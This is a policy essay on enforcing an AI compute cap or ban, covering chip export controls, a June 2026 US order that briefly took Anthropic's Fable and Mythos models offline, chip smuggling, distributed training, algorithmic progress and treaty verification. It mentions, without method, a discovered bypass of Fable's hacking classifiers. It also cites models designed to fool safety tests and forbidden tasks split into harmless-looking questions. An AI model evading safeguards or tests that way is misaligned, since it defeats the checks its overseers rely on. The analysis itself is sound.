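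Nvidia cut the A100 chip's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its computing power alone, and sold this version in China as the A800. It did the same to its next chip, the H100, and called that version the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS stopped testing link speed and began to measure performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. For chips of moderate density, one of the new limits was a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but it had faster memory, which helps a company run a finished model for its users.

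| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence, with easier review from January 2026 |

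These limits are measurable, so officials did not have to guess what a customer would do with a chip. The limits became complicated because BIS wanted to stop some sales and allow others. Each time Nvidia found a gap in the limits, BIS had to work out again which property of a chip mattered. A complete embargo on data-centre chips would have left a smaller gap, but Nvidia would have lost far more business.

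The controls had some effect despite their leaks. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. A rule that a company can dodge by buying a worse product still holds the company back, and that may be all a government wants if it is trying to stay ahead of a rival.

The Biden administration's most ambitious attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered nearly the whole world. It would have sorted countries into tiers, as Combs (2025) describes in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*. Britain, Japan, Taiwan and fifteen other close partners could have bought chips almost freely, while countries such as Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel would have faced limits on how many they could buy. Officials spent a year discussing the rule, according to Chris McGuire,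 who worked on chip policy in that administration and spoke to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

Policy towards China changed direction several times that year. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. It relented in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the much more powerful H200 case by case. It set a score below 21,000 and a limit on memory speed, the property that had made the H20 useful, and added conditions:

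- American customers must have enough of the chip, and sales to China may not exceed half of sales in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer has to check its own customers and keep the chips away from military users.

The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on the value of the chips when they pass through the country for testing. The control began with two numbers and has become a licensing scheme that raises revenue for the government.

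Besides the problem of smuggling, the rules themselves still had loopholes in mid-June 2026. Schneider's episode mentions one involving overseas subsidiaries, for which officials had issued an emergency fix on a Sunday, and another, still open, involving chip foundries. BIS has little money for such work. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

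### A model switched off in one evening

The same small agency took one of the world's most capable AI models offline in a few hours. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had *classifiers* (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to stop people from using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. By Friday night Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

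Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, two unnamed White House officials described a further quarrel over who could use Mythos. They said they had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account and said the company had quickly cut the Korean firm off.

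On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had let officials test Fable before launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said the officials had approved it.

Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with the White House on Thursday. Officials spent much of Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, retelling a Politico report.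 A White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* said export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone, and both models were down by midnight.

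#### Reasons and legal basis

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he did not explain how. Unnamed officials told reporters about the Amazon finding and their loss of trust in the company. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce Department office. Anthropic says researchers from that office have tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

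Anthropic played down the Amazon finding from the start. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including a small one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and nobody has published the government's evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

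Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Lawfare explains that the letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a normal rule requires. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Kessler said the letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

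Lutnick cited two powers. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit for the order. The first power covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. More importantly, it is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

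American law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users never receive its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which amount to a working copy of the model. They send requests and get answers, and BIS had previously classed that sort of cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay points out that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A legal technology firm sued on 23 June. The administration had scrapped a detailed rule for frontier models, the AI Diffusion Rule, a year before it improvised a blunt one. The scrapped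 rule would have created an export category for model weights.

#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

In the intervening weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. *US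 lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, by Frenkel and Swanson, reports that he also reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

### How far the Fable case supports a ban

The government was strong enough to do this to a company worth almost a trillion dollars. Lutnick did it in less than a day, without a new law or inspectors. Anyone with an internet connection could check whether Fable was available, just as anyone could see whether the liquor shop in Glaeser and Shleifer's example was open on a Sunday. Anthropic had also applied to sell shares to the public, so it could hardly risk prosecution.

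Lutnick's order was narrower than the shutdown it caused. It allowed Americans to keep using the models, and he would have considered licences for others. The company shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't separate Americans from other users at short notice. That fits the theory that a flat ban is easier to carry out than a rule with exceptions, although here the difficulty fell on the company rather than on officials.

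Although the shutdown was simple, officials still had to judge whether the bypass was dangerous enough to justify it. If Anthropic's tests are right, they shut down a model for doing what weaker competing models could also do. They would not have had to make that judgment under a compute cap.

The order also lacks the predictability that Yudkowsky wants in law, which would let people avoid its force. Anthropic had gone through the government's voluntary tests days earlier and could not have known from any published rule that it was about to break one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy in private letters to single companies.

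No one stopped developing AI, either. Lutnick's June order restricted who could use two finished models, but it didn't forbid Anthropic to train a successor, and the company kept selling its older models. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell that a company had stopped training than that it had withdrawn a product. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that officials can track. This is a damaging criticism of the June order, but it supports a rule on chips, which do have serial numbers.

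McGuire told Schneider that this approach works only when every company with such a model is under American jurisdiction and on good terms with the government. Chinese developers are not, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are free to download. He estimated in June that openly available models would match Mythos in about eight months. He also found it absurd that Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes let the chips needed for such models go to China.

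In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after making changes. In January 2025, the regulator issued a similar order to DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its main model.

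OpenAI in Italy and Anthropic in Washington both resumed service by agreeing to supervision. Each ban got the company to negotiate, and the result was a detailed arrangement, although a ban was supposed to be simpler than that. Kessler described the June order as this kind of pressure when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary scheme. OpenAI seems to have understood the warning. At the government's request, it released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

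The case is good evidence that an American government can halt the sale of an American model, and that the threat of a halt can sustain a licensing scheme. It is much weaker evidence that the government would keep a ban in place. McGuire wondered how much the market could bear if officials told two or three leading companies that they could release nothing more capable. An indefinite halt would put that pressure on all of them, whereas in June only one company was absent, for less than three weeks.

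### A pause on power in Texas

In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its power grid, with some exclusions. The pause concerns electricity, not what the chips compute, but it is a useful example of a rule that is easy to enforce. A large data centre needs permission before it can draw power from the grid, so officials only have to withhold that permission, without searching for offenders or proving anything in court.

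The same design limits what the pause can do. It doesn't affect data centres that already have power, and a developer can build in another state or perhaps generate its own electricity. The exclusions also make some judgement necessary again, and they give developers a reason to redesign their projects to qualify for an exclusion.

### Detailed rules that work

Some detailed regimes work very well. The Federal Aviation Administration puts each new type of airliner through years of tests and paperwork before approving it, licenses pilots, and oversees maintenance. From February 2009 until January 2025, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. A ban on flying would have been safer still, but the public would not have accepted it.

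The worst failure of this system resembles the one Kokotajlo feared for AI. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide, and the grounding lasted twenty months in the United States. They could keep a blunt ban in reserve because they could see the failure, stop the flights and investigate. Aviation became safe largely because people learned from crashes, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

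Bank regulation is a closer parallel to the supervision of AI companies. In most countries a bank must check who its customers are, watch for suspicious payments and report them. These rules leave a lot to judgement and cover an enormous number of transactions, the combination that Pritchett and Woolcock thought large bureaucracies handle worst. Governments enforce the rules by making banks do most of the checking and punishing them when they don't. American financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its checks and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

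The checks are much better at identifying customers than at stopping crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than one per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. In June 2026, however, Anthropic only needed to identify its customers. If it had identified its users as banks do, it could have barred foreigners and kept serving Americans. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar checks for the foreign customers of cloud-computing companies, but it had not made them final when the Biden administration left office.

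## Could developers get around a limit on computing power?

A developer could break a compute cap by training on chips that inspectors don't know about. It could also obey the cap and still build a more dangerous system by using the permitted computation more efficiently. Better inspection would help find hidden chips, but it wouldn't prevent these efficiency gains.

### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on smuggling comes from American export controls, which keep chips from Chinese buyers who badly want them. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps records of the trade.

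Prosecutors have caught some of the chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy machines to fool auditors. If so, officials enforcing a blunt cap could not rely on simple inspections even to count hardware.

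These quantities are small for the chip industry but large enough for a hidden training run. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,000 H100s, and 1,000 of them could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The world held AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of that stock, a better rate than most customs services achieve, they would miss the equivalent of 157,000 H100s.

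But a worldwide cap would make smuggling harder than it is now. Today a smuggler can buy chips legally in one country and send them to another. Under the MIRI draft, only registered data centres could receive new chips in any significant quantity, so a smuggler would have to take them from a factory or a monitored building. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who doubts the case for a pause.) Chips already smuggled are harder to track, since they may not appear in any sales or financial records. He wants governments to look for existing stockpiles now, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it.

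### Training across many sites

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one building or link a few buildings with fast private cables. Large companies have begun to spread training across more sites because no single site can get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that they have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes building smaller sites near power stations with spare capacity. This would do little to weaken a cap, because inspectors would know about all the sites and could add up the computation.

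Some start-ups and volunteers train models by pooling computers over the internet. Epoch AI found that their three largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest models of the day. The computing power used in pooled runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold. If both trends held, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware.

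Slow connections also waste some of the computation. Splitting a training run among eight groups of machines has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation is that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, though it might be possible with several small data centres.

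The comparison with the frontier is a little misleading for a ban, because the MIRI draft sets its cap far below the frontier. The largest pooled training run had already reached 60 per cent of that cap. Templar, the biggest active network that Epoch AI found, was running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, fast enough to pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days.

It would gain very little by doing so, since dozens of existing models took more compute than that. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Templar would need almost 18 years to match. That is about 500 times the cap, which leaves a wide safety margin. A developer who slightly exceeds the cap breaks the law but endangers no one. To build a dangerous model, a developer would have to exceed the cap enormously, unless its methods were much better than today's.

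A network that recruits strangers over the internet is also easy to find, so a secret one would have to draw on people its organisers already trusted. Peter Barnett suggests that if pooled training became dangerous, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed in them, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies. All of these measures would affect more people than inspections of large data centres do, and he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

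### Phones and laptops

Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives two figures to show that ordinary devices are no substitute for AI chips. The largest decentralised training run had reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised chips. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

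The 0.1 per cent figure matches Epoch AI's finding that pooled training runs were a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, so it rests on estimates for particular models. The 5 to 10 per cent figure is a projection from Plan A, the proposal Alexander was defending. He isn't neutral, since he says in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into the plan, although he isn't listed as an author. Nobody has tried anything like pooling millions of mismatched devices, and the projection depends on guesses about how much work they would waste.

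The figure also applies to a frontier model. If the frontier is 500 times above the MIRI cap, the same calculation implies that combining one or two of every ten thousand devices would be enough to break the cap. That is still perhaps a million machines, which would be very difficult to assemble in secret. But Alexander's reassurance is strongest for a plan like his, which lets development continue under a high cap, because a lower cap gives a government more hardware to worry about.

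### Getting more from finished models

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, and researchers have found ways to improve a model after its main training run. They can give it a short period of further training, known as *post-training*, or let it do more computation before it answers. "Reasoning" models combine both methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase on some science and mathematics tests. On some benchmarks, it was as large as the gain from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

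A cap on training alone would not stop existing models from becoming more capable. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training helps, but it doesn't restrict how long someone runs a model on a hard problem. Peter Barnett thinks this gap may be tolerable, because running a model enough to be dangerous might only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. In an early case it preserved 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a ban, someone could use distillation to bring a small legal model closer to the best existing ones. But Ho points out that distillation doesn't by itself give access to abilities beyond those of the larger model.

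A limit on computing power would be much harder to enforce if somebody trained a truly dangerous model before the ban or in spite of it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere, so Barnett focuses almost entirely on preventing the training run.

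### Better algorithms

A better method can give the same result for less computation. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although Ho prefers "software progress" because much of it may come from better training data. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the cap can do after t years what would now take:

cap × rᵗ

Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, which is 243 (3⁵) times the cap. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the multiplier is about 7,800.

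Estimates of r differ greatly. The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues cite in their treaty, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any one test, which makes it useless for measuring long trends. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. The paper's main method estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and an alternative method gave twentyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the compute needed to match a given level of ability may halve every two months.

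Ho's best guess in 2026 is that progress is about tenfold a year, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. The published estimates he reviewed run from 1.1 to 300. The rate is hard to measure because companies keep their training compute secret, and researchers often have only a handful of models from which to estimate a trend. One critic argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's 2024 paper had found, and Ho called the objection potentially devastating.

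The table applies these rates to the MIRI cap. The last column shows the time until a legal training run could match the largest known runs of 2025, which are assumed to have used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | What a run at the cap equals after five years | Years until it matches the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 |
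| 3× | The 2024 paper | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 10²⁹ | 2.7 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 3.1 × 10³² | 1.6 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe over five years, because a rate measured during a few months of intense competition may not last, especially under a ban. But the margin of 500 disappears in less than a decade at every rate in the table, and in under three years at Ho's best guess.

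Lowering the cap as methods improve would work only while inspectors could detect the smaller runs. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a registered facility, can do 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Once methods were 5,000 times more efficient, those chips could repeat the largest runs of 2025 in the same time. That improvement would take nearly eight years if efficiency tripled every year, and less than four if it rose tenfold every year. After that, lowering the cap would achieve little unless inspectors also looked for much smaller clusters.

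### Would progress slow down under a ban?

All these rates come from a period when companies were spending more on computing every year. A ban would stop that growth, and there is some evidence that better algorithms depend on it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and his co-authors compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at different sizes of training run. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, they estimated that algorithmic changes had together raised efficiency more than 20,000-fold. Two changes that help more at larger scales accounted for 88 per cent of the gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

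If they are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from companies using a couple of old ideas at ever larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller had compute not grown. A cap on compute would then slow algorithmic progress even if nobody enforced the ban on research. Developers would also find it harder to tell good ideas from bad ones, because many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

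Ho takes the argument seriously but does not think it explains everything. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extends the trend by a factor of 100,000, and they did not test the effect of better data. He notes that models improved in the year before he wrote although training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. A developer could keep improving data under a cap, but good data is expensive. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and few investors would fund that kind of spending for a model that nobody is allowed to train or sell.

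AI systems might continue the research. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier, and took the rise as a sign that AI was helping. Existing models could work on better algorithms in a monitored data centre unless inspectors checked what people were using them for. Peter Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the research. He also expects that governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

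The yearly rate would probably be lower under a ban than it is today, though nobody has measured it. At 1.5-fold a year, the low end of the 2024 estimate's uncertainty range, the margin of 500 would last about 15 years.

### How much surveillance would a cap need?

Some critics accept that a cap could work but fear what governments would have to do to enforce it. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because research would move to permissive countries and better algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI possible on a personal computer. He did not claim that supporters wanted a police state, and he said one would be preferable to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, feared that a global government strong enough to enforce the ban would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

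Jeffrey Heninger answered them both in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plant from start to finish until 2023. He admits the dates are slightly unfair, because builders completed some older projects in between. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state, but strict regulation stifled one industry while the rest of society carried on.

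Heninger doesn't think research simply moves abroad when one country restricts it, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and customers, which are hard to build and easy to break up. American rules seem to have slowed nuclear engineering worldwide, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Copying is much easier than inventing. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. He expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically in a long pause as money and talent go elsewhere.

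He names the Soviet biological weapons programme as a problem for his case. He also doesn't fully address a difference between his examples and AI. Nuclear power stayed expensive, so a regulator could control the technology by controlling a few large sites. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold a year, a regulator who starts by watching a few hundred data centres will have to watch ordinary offices within several years.

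The two sides agree more than they seem to about how long ordinary rules could last. Heninger's precedents cover about fifty years, and he reports that Matthew Barnett also thinks existing institutions might manage a pause of that length by steadily tightening regulation. They disagree more about a thousand-year pause. Heninger doubts that even a police state would survive that long, since any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

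If a ban is meant to gain a decade or two, the amount of surveillance it needs depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve after it begins. If money and talent leave the field and progress slows to 1.5-fold a year, inspectors could concentrate on large buildings for about fifteen years. If progress continues at tenfold a year, governments would soon have to monitor small clusters or keep track of the people who might find better methods. Peter Barnett suggests regular interviews with AI researchers. That would be intrusive for a few thousand people, but far from a police state. The interviewers would have to be experts to notice what a researcher leaves out.

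### Chips and controlled medicines

Alexander compares Plan A with controls on medicines to answer the charge that it would create an Orwellian state. American makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall must register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must do the same. They must also prove that thieves can't easily get in, and they record each sale in a database that doctors can read. These rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds them extremely annoying. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't make, sell or take such medicines never notice the rules.

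He expects Plan A to make the AI chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95 per cent of American industries, up from about the middle, and to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. He says buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the price of a given amount of computation already falls by 30 per cent a year. The regulation estimates are guesses by him, a chip expert and an AI model.

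The comparison with prescription drugs is good evidence that a free society can track a dangerous product from factory to customer, but weaker evidence that the tracking would be tight enough. Many people in the United States get Xanax and Adderall without a prescription, and the system is still useful because it reduces how many do. Controls meant to prevent even one superintelligence would have to fail far less often.

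Plan A also has a weakness that the MIRI draft lacks, because it would make companies publish the research behind their models so that no company or country could gain an overwhelming lead. Hidden developers could read that research too. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years one of today's frontier models would require only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the world's phones and computers, down from 5 to 10 per cent. The joint inspectors would have to rely even more on knowing where the hardware is.

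Alexander says that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, and that Plan A would add restrictions only if consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from today's total. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, or earlier if AI set off an economic boom. Governments might then limit and tax consumer chips, or require manufacturers to redesign them so they can't train AI.

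Many of his readers objected to the redesign. AI training and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, so it isn't obvious how to make a chip that can do one and not the other. Some did not want any device in their homes to restrict which calculations they could run. Others predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below the legal limit, as Nvidia did under the export rules, and that officials would respond by widening the definition until it covered most computers. Critics also reject the common comparison with uranium. A government can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, but people use the chips directly, for thousands of purposes.

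Defenders reply that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time, and that AI chips are specialised enough to identify from their specifications. An H100 has far more memory and faster links to other chips than a gaming card. But a contributor to the MIRI draft has conceded that an H100 probably has less than ten times the raw performance of the best gaming cards. If so, fewer than 160 of those cards would match the raw performance of the 16 H100s that the draft allows. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to its technical body, which would have to decide whether the best gaming cards count and revisit that decision with each new generation.

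## Could rival countries check that a ban is being kept?

Even if the United States and China can each enforce a compute cap at home, neither is likely to stop building frontier AI while it suspects the other of continuing in secret. David Krueger thinks a ban's greatest advantage over regulation is that it gives the two countries less to check and less to argue about.

### Krueger's argument

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger (2026) uses "stopping AI" to mean an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, including the factories. He calls this "easier" than regulation in the sense that it is a more workable way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asks what would happen after the United States and China had signed the treaty, and sets aside whether politicians would adopt it.

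Suppose the treaty instead lets AI development continue in certain authorised directions. Both countries keep their chips and keep making more, so each has to make sure the other isn't diverting some or running a hidden factory. This gets harder as chips improve, because a dangerous project needs fewer of them. If a shipment goes missing in America, China has to trust that the Americans really lost it. Krueger says an "enforcement clock" starts whenever monitoring fails like this, and that the dispute could quickly lead to war.

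The two countries also have to agree on which computations to allow. They could write a fixed list that permits people to run existing models but not to train them further. Krueger considers that a form of stopping, though he isn't sure it goes far enough. People could still make an AI more powerful without training it, by having it build better tools and write better instructions for itself. They could also break a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless.

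If the list has to change over time, the countries need a common safety standard. No set of tests can currently show that an AI won't go rogue, and a developer can design a model to fool any particular test. China and America may also disagree about what counts as safe. Krueger thinks the agreement could fail at every point that needs judgement and negotiation.

Finally, Krueger compares how quickly countries with and without working chips could break out of a treaty. A country with chips can announce that it is leaving and use them as it likes. It might need months to train a stronger model, but only days, or even seconds, to adapt an existing one or put it to a forbidden use. A country without chips or factories would have to rebuild them first, which Krueger expects would take years and give other governments time to negotiate.

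This is his best argument, but it supports only a ban that gets rid of the hardware. Under the MIRI draft, the chips would stay in registered data centres and keep running today's models. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a country with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and match the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. Dismantling the supply chain would avoid that danger but do enormous damage. A reader of *Stop AI*, a LessWrong post, thought dismantling it was basically impossible and feared that the damage would be enough to end technological progress.

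The history of arms control only partly supports another reader's argument for Krueger's side, which was that governments have enforced bans on nuclear and chemical weapons more easily than limits on how many a country may have. The United States and the Soviet Union successfully counted each other's missiles under treaties that allowed thousands of warheads, because missiles are big and few enough for inspectors to check. The Soviet Union also broke a complete ban on biological weapons by running a secret programme.

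### Is the easier policy the better one?

One reader used Krueger's own method to argue against him. If political difficulties don't count, the reader argued, then regulation should be better than a ban, because it would keep more of the benefits of AI as long as everybody complied. And if the temptation to break the rules counts against regulation, then the unwillingness to sign should count against a ban, since in both cases governments are following what they take to be their interests.

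Krueger accepted that this was a good point. He answered by imagining a magic wand that can get any policy adopted but can't control what people do afterwards. He would therefore consider the temptation to cheat when judging a policy, but not the difficulty of getting countries to sign it.

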